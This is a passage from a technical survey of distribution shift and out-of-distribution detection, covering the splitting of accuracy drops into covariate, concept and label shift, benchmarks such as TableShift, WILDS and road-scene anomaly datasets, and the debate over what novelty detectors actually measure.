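|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 to 64 | 60% | 30% | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| Under 25 | 40% | 40% | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| 65 and over | 0% | 30% | 0% | – | 50% |

The overall error rises by 23 percentage points, from 14% to 37%. On the shared inputs, the error is 15% under the old relation and 30% under the new one, so concept shift accounts for 15 of the 23 points. Covariate shift accounts for the other 8, with 1 point from the rise between 14% and 15% and 7 from the rise between 30% and 37%.

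Tabulating inputs like this is impossible with many features, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. The classifier estimates the probability π that an input came from the test data. If the two samples are equally large, a training example gets weight π and a test example gets weight 1 − π. People over 65 have π = 1, so their test examples get weight 0. Unlike the importance weights described earlier, these weights cannot exceed 1.

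Cai and colleagues divide a model's drop in performance into three parts and suggest a different remedy for each. If much of the drop comes from a changed mix of familiar kinds of people, the developer can reweight the old data. If much of it comes from a changed relationship between inputs and labels, the developer may need new labels or an extra input that explains the change. If much of it comes from unfamiliar kinds of people, the developer needs examples of them.

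The middle part measures lost accuracy, not the size of the concept shift. For example, if a model predicts that everyone in some group has a job and employment in that group then rises, p(y|x) has changed but the model's error falls.

### When few inputs are common

Now suppose 98% of the test population is over 65, and the other two groups make up 1% each. The concept-shift part is still about 15 points, but it depends on 2% of the test inputs. In a test sample of 1,000, that is 20 people, so the estimate has a standard error of about 10 points.

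The other 98% cannot contribute to the concept-shift part. The model is wrong about half of the people over 65, and the method attributes all of those errors to covariate shift, because the training data contain no relation between being over 65 and having a job, so no such relation could have changed. If the two datasets share no inputs, the concept-shift part is undefined. Chen and Xia proved the same ambiguity for support mismatch. A small concept-shift part may therefore mean only that the two datasets have little in common.

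The exact choice of s matters less. Making it proportional to the smaller of the two densities raises the concept-shift part in the original example from 15 points to 15.7. Cai and colleagues also found that their conclusions were not very sensitive to this choice.

### Census and traffic data

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied this split to five datasets in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. Three come from the US census and record income, house moves and public health insurance. The other two cover the severity of road accidents and the length of taxi rides. The table shows the seven cases they examined most closely. The drop in accuracy is for XGBoost, a standard tree-based model. The last column, R², measures, from 0 to 1, how closely accuracy on the new data follows accuracy on the old data across 22 methods with 200 settings each.

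| Task | Change | Drop in points | Due to concept shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| House moves | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi rides | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
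| Income | Mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The last row shows an artificial shift, which Liu and colleagues created by resampling Californians by age because they could find few natural shifts in which changes in the inputs caused most of the drop in performance. In 169 pairs of places or times, performance dropped by more than 8 points. They report in one passage that concept shift caused more than half of the drop in 87% of these pairs, and in another that it was the main cause in 80%. Both figures cover only pairs with large drops, so they do not show how common concept shift is when a model trained in one place is used in a similar one.

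Liu and colleagues attribute the concept shifts to missing inputs, and the Puerto Rico case supports this. The largest changes were among college-educated people in business, education and similar occupations. Because the main language is English in California and Spanish in Puerto Rico, they added each person's English proficiency from the census. With this input, the drop was 2.1 points instead of 10.3. The same input made no significant difference for a move from California to South Dakota. A concept shift of this kind depends on the chosen inputs as much as on the two places.

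Special training methods helped much less. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a model for the worst distribution within a set distance of the training data. Its results varied greatly with the settings, and its rank changed from case to case. Methods designed for unbalanced data or for fairness did about as well as plain XGBoost. Tree-based models were among the most accurate on the new data in six of the seven cases. But they lost about as much accuracy as the other models, so their advantage probably came from fitting the old data better.

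Choosing the settings with labelled data from the new place substantially improved both DRO and the tree-based models. In the Puerto Rico case, adding labelled data from 250 people in the groups with the largest concept shift raised accuracy more than adding labelled data from 250 people chosen at random.

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; revised August 2025) expands the earlier study to eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. It again found that concept shift was the most common kind and that robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and how its settings were chosen affected the results more than the set of distributions that DRO guards against. Because it builds on the earlier study, it is not an independent replication.

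### Drops that follow label frequencies

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) tests models on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, each with a test set from a different group than the training data, such as other schools, regions or types of insurance. The best tuned tree-based model lost between 1.3 and 34.5 points. The loss was smallest when predicting income in another region and largest when predicting whether students at other schools would answer the next question correctly.

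Across tasks and 19 methods, the size of the drop in accuracy correlated with the change in label frequencies (0.71). The four tasks with the largest changes in label frequencies also had the four largest drops. Accuracy on familiar data and the change in label frequencies together accounted for over 99% of the variation in accuracy on shifted data. The estimated sizes of the covariate and concept shifts had no clear relation to the drop.

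Much of the apparent conflict comes from the definitions, because a change in label frequencies usually changes p(y|x) too. In the clinic's outbreak, for example, the error rate of the rule "everyone is healthy" rises from 10% to 50%. The method of Cai and colleagues divides those 40 points into 3, 29 and 8, and attributes the 29 (72%) to concept shift, although the outbreak is a pure label shift. Gardner and colleagues would see a large drop in accuracy alongside a large change in label frequencies, which is also a correct description.

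Cai and colleagues note that their method can condition on the label instead of the inputs. For the outbreak, the middle part then compares the rule's errors before and after, separately for sick and healthy patients. The rule is wrong about every sick patient and right about every healthy one in both periods, so the middle part is zero and all 40 points come from the change in label frequencies. Applying both versions to the same pairs of places would show how much of the concept shift that Liu and colleagues measured is label shift, which a developer can correct with unlabelled data.

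The studies also chose different shifts. Liu and colleagues focused on drops above 8 points, mostly between places, whereas several TableShift tasks split people by a variable closely tied to the outcome. In one, the goal is to predict whether people repay a home loan, and they are split by an outside estimate of their credit risk, so the share who repay is bound to differ between the groups.

Researchers still disagree about the cause of whatever label frequencies do not explain. Gardner and colleagues suggest that covariate shift may be the main cause, because the models' predictions changed most where the inputs changed most (a correlation of 0.99). But a fixed model's predictions depend only on its inputs, so the distribution of those predictions would change with p(x) whether or not p(y|x) had changed. Gardner and colleagues present the finding as exploratory, and the direct split by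 Liu and colleagues is stronger evidence on this point.

No method tested in TableShift eliminated the drops in accuracy. The robust methods reduced them mostly by doing worse on familiar data. Methods meant to withstand label shift often lowered accuracy on both familiar and shifted data, but they had no data from the new group. The label-shift corrections described earlier do use such data, so these results are little evidence of how well those corrections work.

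### What a few labels add across 7,650 shifts

In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) extended the measurements to every ordered pair of 51 US states and similar areas, which gives 2,550 shifts for each of the three census tasks, or 7,650 in all. They again found that most of the lost accuracy came from concept shift. The pairs are far from independent, since each area appears in 100 of them for each task, but the result no longer depends on a few hand-picked cases.

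They then tested whether a language model's general knowledge could make up for some of what the census columns leave out. They wrote each person's record as text, such as "The [feature name] is [value]", and the language model converted it into 4,096 numbers. A small neural network learned to predict the label from those numbers.

Without adaptation, the language-model features worked well for income and house moves but not for health insurance. The table shows how often these features came first against methods that used the ordinary columns, counting only the pairs in which the best method beat the next best by more than one point.

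| Task | No adaptation | After training on 32 labelled people from the new area |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| House moves | 78% | 86% |
| Health insurance | 45% | 56% |

The labels helped most on the pairs where the relation had changed most. On health insurance, training on the 32 people raised macro F1, which weights the two classes equally, by 1.2 points on average over all 2,550 pairs, but by 5.4 points on the 500 pairs with the largest concept shift. On those 500 pairs, the adapted network beat XGBoost by 2.2 points.

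Adaptation used 64 labels in total, because Zeng and colleagues used another 32 people from the new area to choose the settings. They also used those 32 to choose settings for the unadapted models. When they used all 64 to choose settings instead of splitting them evenly, the results were clearly worse for house moves and health insurance, and only slightly worse for income.

Background text about each state, from Wikipedia or GPT-4, helped on some tasks and hurt on others. A few labels from the new area gave more reliable information about what had changed there.

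### New sites for wildlife cameras

Liu and colleagues expect less concept shift in photographs than in tables, because a photograph usually contains nearly everything needed to label it. The iWildCam dataset tests models on shifts in photographs taken by automatic cameras around the world. It is part of WILDS, a collection of benchmarks for shifts that occur in practice. The model must name the animal, if there is one, in photographs from cameras not used in training. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, note that cameras differ markedly in angle, lighting and background.

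Species frequencies also differ between sites. Suppose deer outnumber antelope nine to one at the old sites, and the ratio is reversed at a new one. A blurred night photograph that fits both animals equally well shows a deer with probability 90% at the old sites and 10% at the new one. If the photograph is clear, the correct label doesn't depend on the site. The new frequencies therefore change p(y|x) only for unclear photographs. The new backgrounds can cause errors even on clear ones, if the model has learned to associate certain places with certain animals.

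High average accuracy, such as the 91% that LLaVA-1.5 reached on wildlife photographs, can hide such failures. If one species fills 90% of a test set, a model that recognises no other species can still score 90%.

### Does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy on shifted data?

If accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on shifted data, a developer can deploy the model that does best on familiar data. Miller and colleagues tested this with more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large image networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data, using a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The points often lay close to a straight line, with an R² above 0.99 for several new versions of CIFAR-10 and 0.98 for satellite images from later years.

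Models that follow the line can all lose a great deal of accuracy and still stay in the same order. A dataset can also have more than one line. On iWildCam, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained only on the wildlife photographs, with an R² of 0.88 for the first group and 0.54 for the second.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. On tissue images from a new hospital, models that were 95% accurate at the old hospitals were anywhere from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% accurate. In Liu and colleagues' tabular data, accuracy on the old data predicted accuracy on the new data poorly when concept shift was strong. Hu and colleagues' reversed rankings on faces fit the same pattern.

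TableShift found a correlation of 0.81 between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data, which seems to support a linear relationship. But that figure pools 15 tasks, and a task that is easy for one group is probably easy for another. The pooled correlation could be high even if accuracy on familiar data were a poor guide to which model to choose for any one task. Liu and colleagues calculated R² across models on the same task and the same shift, which is closer to the developer's problem of choosing a model.

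Models with higher accuracy on familiar data can even do worse on shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data, together with irrelevant features, can be enough to cause this.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features. They show that the linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined still show this relationship, so they conclude that these benchmarks leave out such shifts.

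Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* illustrates the problem with cows photographed on grass and camels on sand. Suppose one model recognises the animals by shape and is right 80% of the time everywhere, while another uses only the background and is right 90% of the time in training. If backgrounds still match the animals in 85% of test photographs, the benchmark ranks the model that uses only the background higher on both datasets. The shape model does better in testing only if backgrounds match in fewer than 80% of the photographs.

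Whether such a benchmark is "misspecified" depends on its purpose. If cows and camels keep to their usual backgrounds at the new sites, the test correctly identifies the best model for those sites. That result doesn't show that the model will also work well where the animals appear against other backgrounds.

An average over a single test set can also hide images on which accuracy does not rise with accuracy on familiar data. Suppose a model's accuracy rises from 80% to 90% on 60% of the test images but falls from 60% to 50% on the rest. Its overall accuracy still rises, from 72% to 74%. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searched standard benchmarks for subsets on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse. Some of these subsets contained more than half of the test set. The large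 subsets and the recognisable content shared by the selected images are more convincing evidence than the small subsets, which a search can find by chance.

### Changes over time in education and commerce

TableShift mostly compares groups of people, but the data a deployed model receives also changes over time. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) contrasts TableShift with TabReD, a benchmark in which models are trained on earlier records and tested on later ones.

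*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* used data from five school years between 2019 and 2024 to test models that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. It drew ten samples of 50,000 assignments from each year, trained the models on one year and tested them on later ones. It measured AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Every model's AUC fell as it aged. The drop was about 0.03 for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, an older method with about 2,000 parameters, and about 0.17 for SAKT-E, a neural network with 12.4 million parameters.

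The share of correct answers fell from 73% to 66% over the five years, but this alone cannot explain the losses in AUC. AUC compares one correct answer with one wrong answer, so a pure label shift leaves it unchanged. Either the inputs changed within each class or the relation between inputs and labels changed in some other way. The study describes the cause as concept drift without separating these possibilities. SAKT-E tracks individual exercises, whereas the other models track the skills behind them, so a change in the exercises teachers set may have lowered its AUC more.

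In commerce, true labels may arrive late or never, so companies need to detect a shift before they can measure its effect. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on 137.5 million rows of data from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. The data had no outcome column, so they constructed a label and altered the data in known ways. The best detector, which compares averages of many functions of the inputs and the label, caught 80% of the strong shifts and raised false alarms in 3% of the unchanged data. When the alterations flipped fewer than 0.6% of labels, neither of the two best detectors was reliable. Another detector, which checks each column separately, raised an alarm everywhere because some columns were effectively identification numbers.

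Pullu and colleagues note that in deployment such a test may use the model's own output as the "label". Like any test without true labels, it then can't detect a pure concept shift.

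## Tests with object classes absent from training

The models in the census, school and wildlife studies met unfamiliar people and places, but the right answer was always on their list of labels. The classifier for cars and lorries had no right label for the picture of a tram. Its last layer computes one number for each known class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z₁ to z_K into probabilities:

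p(c|x) = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

These probabilities add up to 1 even for the tram. The largest can be close to 1, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the tram looks a little like a lorry and not at all like a car, the model outputs "lorry" with high confidence.

To avoid this, developers add a detector, which gives each input a novelty score and rejects inputs that score above a threshold.

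### Three common scores

Suppose a classifier trained on cars and lorries gives a familiar car logits of 8 for "car" and 2 for "lorry", and gives a tram, a class absent from training, logits of −1 and 3. The simplest detector rejects an input if its highest class probability is low. That probability is 99.8% for the car and 98.2% for the tram, so a threshold separates them only if it falls within that narrow range. Still, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this score remains competitive with newer ones.

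The energy score adds up the evidence for all classes instead of comparing it:

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

The detector rejects inputs with high energy. The car has an energy of −8.0 and the tram −3.0. Adding 5 to every logit would lower the energy by 5 but leave the probabilities unchanged. Energy therefore depends on the overall level of the logits, which does not affect the highest probability.

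Other detectors use the features that the last layer receives. The best known measures the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

D(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ

Here e(x) is the list of features for input x, μ_c is the average list for training images of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary within classes. A deviation counts for more in a feature that usually varies little. If the features are uncorrelated, a deviation of 2 adds 1 to the distance when the feature's standard deviation is 2, and 16 when it is ½. The detector rejects inputs that are far from every class.

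### How researchers measure a detector

The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the same measure as the AUC of the student models. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen novel image gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing gives 50%.

AUROC covers all thresholds at once, but a deployed system has to use one. Many papers therefore also report false alarms at 95% detection, or FPR@95. They set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of novel images, then measure the share of familiar images it rejects. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines the measure this way. Li and colleagues use the same name when they set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images, then measure the share of novel images it accepts. A value of 60% means that the detector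 wrongly rejects 60% of familiar images under the first definition, but that it misses 60% of novel images under the second.

### Fog and novel objects

Suppose a road camera takes 1,000 images. Of these, 800 are familiar, 150 show known classes in fog and 50 show novel objects. A detector flags 5% of the familiar images, 60% of the foggy ones and 70% of the novel ones. It raises 40 + 90 + 35 = 165 alarms, of which 35 (21%) are for novel objects. Without the foggy images, 35 of its 75 alarms (47%) would be for novel objects.

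Fog weakens the evidence for every class, so a car in fog might produce logits of 2 and 0.5. Its highest probability is 82% and its energy is −2.2, so both scores rank it as more novel than the tram above. No threshold on either score can accept the foggy car and reject the tram.

An overall AUROC can hide the fact that a detector barely distinguishes foggy images of known classes from images of new classes, because it is a weighted average over the groups of known images. If about a sixth of the known images are foggy, and the detector's AUROC is 55% against those and 90% against the rest, the overall figure is still 84%.

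### Benchmarks that include both changes

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) tests whether a detector accepts known classes even when they look different from the training data, and rejects only new classes.

One of the three benchmarks uses a small network trained on MNIST, the handwritten digits used in earlier sections. In the standard test, a detector must separate 10,000 further MNIST digits from images of other things. The full-spectrum test adds 35,330 digits from two other collections, USPS (scanned post) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), which also count as known. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

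| Novel images | Highest probability, standard | Highest probability, full-spectrum | SEM, standard | SEM, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 88.8 | 32.5 | 99.5 | 96.7 |
| Clothes | 99.4 | 39.7 | 95.0 | 80.2 |
| Textures | 99.3 | 64.3 | 77.3 | 74.5 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 98.7 | 52.2 | 94.2 | 69.3 |

An AUROC of 32.5% means the detector usually ranks a known digit as more novel than a letter. The drop is this large partly because 78% of the known digits in the test set come from the two added collections.

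Yang and colleagues also tried a score based only on the averages and standard deviations of the network's first-layer outputs, which reflect the style of an image more than its content. In the standard test, this score reached at least 99.8% on every set of novel images. A detector could therefore pass that test with almost no information about what the images showed.

SEM, their proposed score, tries to remove style:

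SEM(x) = log p(features) − log p(style)

A low SEM value counts as a sign of novelty. The formula assumes that the features combine content and style, and that the two are independent, so an unfamiliar style lowers both terms by the same amount and cancels out. But when novel images do differ in style, SEM ignores a useful clue. The table also shows that SEM does far worse than the highest probability on textures in the standard test.

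Results on chest X-rays were just as uneven. When some of the known X-rays came from other hospitals, SEM separated CT scans from them with an AUROC of 99.5%, compared with 11.3% when the highest probability was used as the score. But SEM reached only 52.5% on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, which look much less like chest X-rays than CT scans do.

MNIST digits and photographed house numbers are an extreme pair. Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison with classifiers for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They divided the novel classes into a near group, which is hard for existing detectors, and a far group, which is easier. For the full-spectrum test, they added known classes with blur and other corruptions or in different styles, as well as newly collected photographs. The table again gives AUROC in per cent. GradNorm uses the size of the gradients an input produces,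 and SHE compares the input's features with those typical of the predicted class.

| Score | Near, standard | Near, full-spectrum | Far, standard | Far, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 76.0 | 60.8 | 85.2 | 72.3 |
| GradNorm | 73.0 | 62.7 | 90.3 | 83.5 |
| SHE | 73.8 | 61.2 | 90.9 | 83.0 |

Most detectors' scores fell by more than 10 points on near classes. The score for MOS, which first groups the classes into broader categories, fell the least, from 72.9% to 66.2%. Training the classifier with AugMix, which mixes several distorted versions of each training image, raised SHE's full-spectrum score on near classes from 61.2% to 69.7%, the best Zhang and colleagues found.

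Results on the altered images alone are worse than the averages. The full-spectrum test has about 50,000 altered images and 45,000 ordinary ones. For the average to fall from 76.0% to 60.8%, the highest probability must have an AUROC of about 47% on the altered images, slightly worse than guessing. The same arithmetic shows that the classifier labelled only about 35% of those images correctly, so many of the "false alarms" prevented a wrong answer.

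*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) tested seven detectors and looked separately at altered images that the classifier got right. None of the detectors could reject a large share of images of new classes without also rejecting a large share of these correctly classified images.

No detection score is best in every test, even without the appearance change. In Zhang and colleagues' standard tests, a detector based on distance to the nearest training examples scored 90.6% on near classes for CIFAR-10 but 71.1% for ImageNet. Mahalanobis distance scored 55.4% on ImageNet's near classes, compared with 75.9% for energy. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested detectors on 56 classifiers and attributed over 20% of the variation in performance to the particular pairing of classifier and detector, so a developer can't safely pick a detector from a ranking made with another model. More elaborate training that raised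 a classifier's accuracy sometimes made detection worse.

### Models that match images with words

CLIP, a vision-language model, was trained on captioned images and classifies a picture by comparing it with written class names. Its developer can add "tram" to the list of names without retraining. The training data very probably included trams, so a "novel" class here means one missing from the list, not from the training data.

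Zhang and colleagues compared CLIP, without further training, with an ImageNet classifier of the same design and size. CLIP was much better at detecting far classes, in both the standard and the full-spectrum test, but had no clear advantage on near ones. DINOv2, which learned from images without labels or captions, beat the ImageNet classifier in every comparison once Zhang and colleagues had trained a final layer for it. Most existing detectors don't work with CLIP's way of classifying, so this early comparison may understate what CLIP can do.

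One method uses a negative vocabulary, a list of names for things outside the known classes, and rejects an image that matches one of these names better than any known class. Even a well-designed vocabulary covers only the objects on its list. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a benchmark for detectors, analyses how to design such vocabularies. Its novel images come from ImageNet's validation set, so detectors can't identify them by a difference in source.

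### Finding unknown objects in a scene

A road scene can contain many familiar objects and one unfamiliar one, so a score for the whole image is of limited use. Object detectors draw a box around each object and name it. In open-set object detection, the model must also box objects of unknown classes and mark them as unknown. It can fail by giving such an object the name of a known class or by treating it as background. Detectors easily learn the second mistake because training usually treats everything without a label as background.

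The choice of "unknown" objects also matters. For a related task on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, *Mask2Anomaly* (2023) removes the labels of 5%, 10% or 20% of the classes from the training set. The objects stay in the pictures, so the model still trains on images that contain them. CODA, a road dataset for object detectors, instead consists of real driving scenes with boxes around the unusual objects.

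In most other road benchmarks, the model must label every pixel and mark those that belong to unknown objects. Many of the tested models were trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from Germany and nearby countries, labelled with 19 classes such as road, car and pedestrian. The benchmarks differ mainly in where the unknown objects come from.

| Dataset | Unknown objects | Test images |
|---|---|---|
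| StreetHazards | Inserted into computer-generated streets | 1,500 |
| Fishyscapes, first part | Pasted into Cityscapes photographs | 1,000 |
| Fishyscapes, second part | Small objects on real German streets | 275 |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | Unusual objects anywhere in real photographs | 100 |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | Real obstacles on the road, some at night or in snow | 327 |

Pasting a novel object into an image keeps the rest of the scene unchanged, but a model may detect the object by its edges. A simulator changes the look of every pixel. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out that the German street scenes in Fishyscapes resemble Cityscapes in camera, lighting and location. They therefore test novel objects with little change of appearance. The obstacle images in SegmentMeIfYouCan contain 31 kinds of obstacle and look quite different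 from Cityscapes. A poor score on them could come from the obstacles, from changes in appearance such as snow, or from both.

More recent datasets focus on difficult conditions. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) adds varied weather and busier traffic. *DriveOSS* (2026) covers 52 real driving scenes in 3D, including night, rain and snow, and reports that unseen objects remain a major challenge for current systems. Separating the effects of the objects from those of the conditions requires keeping the unknown objects fixed while varying the conditions.

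### Unknown objects on Indian roads

*A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (Laskar, Vojir and colleagues, 2025) compares models trained on different data. The test set has 980 images of Indian roads with real unknown objects, such as tyres, animals, water tanks and piles of sand. Some models were trained on 3,436 other Indian images, which contained only known classes, and others on 2,975 images from Cityscapes. The training sets are similar in size, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the results.

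The table shows three methods. RbA marks regions that match none of the known classes, and UNO combines an extra "unknown" class with the model's uncertainty. Both were also trained on some examples of unknown objects. PixOOD compares each pixel's features, taken from a pretrained network, with those of the known classes. All figures are percentages of pixels.

| Method | False alarms at 95% detection, Indian training | Same, Cityscapes training | Detection at 5% false alarms, Indian training | Same, Cityscapes training |
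|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | 3.9 | 80.7 | 95.9 | 78.9 |
| UNO | 3.0 | 92.9 | 96.9 | 79.1 |
| PixOOD | 39.4 | 73.7 | 50.9 | 33.2 |

When trained on Cityscapes, UNO has to flag nearly the whole scene to catch 95% of the unknown pixels. The results in the last two columns are better. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of ordinary pixels, UNO still catches 79% of the unknown ones. But unknown objects fill only about 2% of these images, so roughly seven in ten pixels flagged at that threshold are ordinary.

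Recognition of the known classes declines less. UNO's overlap with the correct regions, averaged over the known classes, is 74% after Indian training and 68% after Cityscapes training. When UNO must also detect 95% of the unknown pixels, the Cityscapes figure drops to 12%, because it labels so much of the ordinary scene as unknown. A developer who measured only the known classes would see a 6-point loss but miss the larger loss from these false detections.

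Differences in labelling may explain part of the gap. Indian roads often have blurred edges, so Laskar and colleagues label the drivable strip beside the road as road. They also treat traffic cones as unknown. For models trained on Cityscapes, inputs and labels therefore shift together even within the known classes, because the scenes look different and the definition of "road" has changed.

The ranking of methods depends on which part of the image is scored. When Laskar and colleagues counted only road pixels and unknown objects, switching from Indian to Cityscapes training data raised PixOOD's false-alarm rate at 95% detection from 4.3% to 5.1%, and UNO's from 1.2% to 90.8%. PixOOD was by far the most stable method on the road, where a missed object matters most, even though it had the worst false-alarm rates across the whole scene after training on Indian data.

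Poor light had a similar effect without any change of country. After training on Indian data, RbA's false-alarm rate at 95% detection was 3.4% by day and 74.4% in images taken at night, at dawn, in rain or in fog. Its average precision, which summarises all thresholds, fell only from 80% to 75%, so average precision alone would hide the failure. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) reports that detectors trained on German streets also raised many false alarms on Indian roads, and more at night, though it bases this on inspecting example images.

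### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues think these failures follow from what the scores measure. Scores based on logits measure how uncertain the classifier is about which known label to choose, and distance scores measure whether the features are unusual. Neither type of score measures the probability that an input came from a different distribution.

The simplest example is a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and lorries. It was 95% accurate, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, since nothing in its training required it to tell the two apart. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that detection is learnable when a gap separates known from new inputs, but a gap that exists in the images can be missing from a classifier's features.

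A classifier can also be uncertain about familiar images, such as the many ImageNet photographs that show several known objects and so have more than one correct label. Uncertainty scores separated these photographs from novel images with an AUROC of only about 60%. The scores also often fail to flag novel images. Across 14 ImageNet models, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of novel ones.

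To find out how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from examples of both familiar and novel images. Even the oracle made errors on difficult sets, which they call irreducible. That is slightly too strong, because a non-linear classifier might separate images that a linear one can't. They reduced the remaining error by using novel images to choose which feature directions to keep, which raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one set of novel images made detection worse on others, so a developer can't choose them in advance.

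They also examine several proposed remedies:

- Outlier exposure trains the classifier to be uncertain about a collection of extra images. It improved detection on most benchmarks but lowered accuracy on altered images of known classes by over 10%.
- An extra "none of these" class works only for objects like its training examples. A network that learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class, could reject bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.
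- Bayesian methods measure uncertainty about the network's parameters. With enough familiar data that uncertainty disappears, but novel objects do not.
- Larger models help slowly. A very large version of DINOv2 still had more than 5% error from features that the oracle could not separate.

Another method models p(x), the distribution of familiar inputs, and rejects unlikely inputs. Li and colleagues object that the right quantity is the ratio p(x|novel)/p(x), which p(x) alone does not determine. In their example, familiar and novel inputs follow normal distributions with means 0 and 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A model that wrongly places their mean far below 0 gives 92.1%, because it ranks larger numbers as more novel.

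The example is correct, but it depends on knowing where the novel inputs are. If their mean were −2, the absurd model's AUROC would be 7.9% and the perfect model's would still be 85.5%. Without that knowledge, modelling the familiar data well is more sensible, even though it is not optimal for any particular kind of novel input.

### Replies and related evidence

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), the most direct reply, supports the diagnosis but adds another cause of poor scores. It examines a document detector with an AUROC of 32.6%, well below chance. The benchmark treated memos as novel, but the model had trained on them and the detector's reference data included them. Retraining without memos raised the AUROC to 91.1%. This kind of leak seems rare in standard image benchmarks. A test for it flagged only one of 24 dataset pairs, and that pair is difficult for other reasons.

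Balachandran describes the work as complementing Li and colleagues' and finds the same kind of gap after the correction. On four document classes, a reader trained with examples of the novel class beat the best ordinary detector by 5 to 10 points. Detectors that scored between 86% and 94% on those classes were clearly useful, regardless of what they measured.

*MOOD* (2026) found both kinds of failure in models that predict the properties of materials. On two of five tasks, a classifier trained with unfamiliar examples found a signal that the average detector missed. Its advantage shrank to less than 5 points against the best single detector, but a developer without unfamiliar examples wouldn't know which detector was best. On the other three tasks, the features contained little signal.

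*Can We Ignore Labels in Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) proves that a detector trained without labels fails if what it learns shares no information with the labels. For example, a network that learned to describe only the backgrounds of images could not detect a new animal.

### What a detector should flag

The dispute is partly about which inputs a model should reject. Li and colleagues report that a language model trained on Multi-NLI, a set of sentence pairs, accepted more than 95% of the pairs in another set, SNLI, and they count this as a failure. Under the full-spectrum definition, however, accepting them was correct, because SNLI has the same task and the same three labels.

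*TrustLoRA* (2025) proposes a different target, failure detection. The system should accept an input only if the classifier will label it correctly, so it should reject novel objects and any known objects the classifier would mislabel. Most users need this, but existing detectors may not provide it. According to *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026), methods tuned to find novel inputs generally do less well at catching errors.

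Safety engineers often start from the conditions they designed the system for. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* gives the example of a car built for Europe that encounters a Chinese traffic sign, which it should flag as outside those conditions. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tests monitors on novel objects, on changed surroundings such as fog, and on both together.

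How well the detector performs in the fog example depends on what it is meant to detect. If only novel objects count, 35 of its 165 alarms are correct. Suppose the classifier mislabels 60 of the 150 foggy images and the detector flags 50 of those. Under failure detection, at least 85 alarms are correct. If the designers never approved the car for fog, 125 are correct, but the detector also misses 60 foggy images it should have flagged.

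## Experiments with models that adapt at test time

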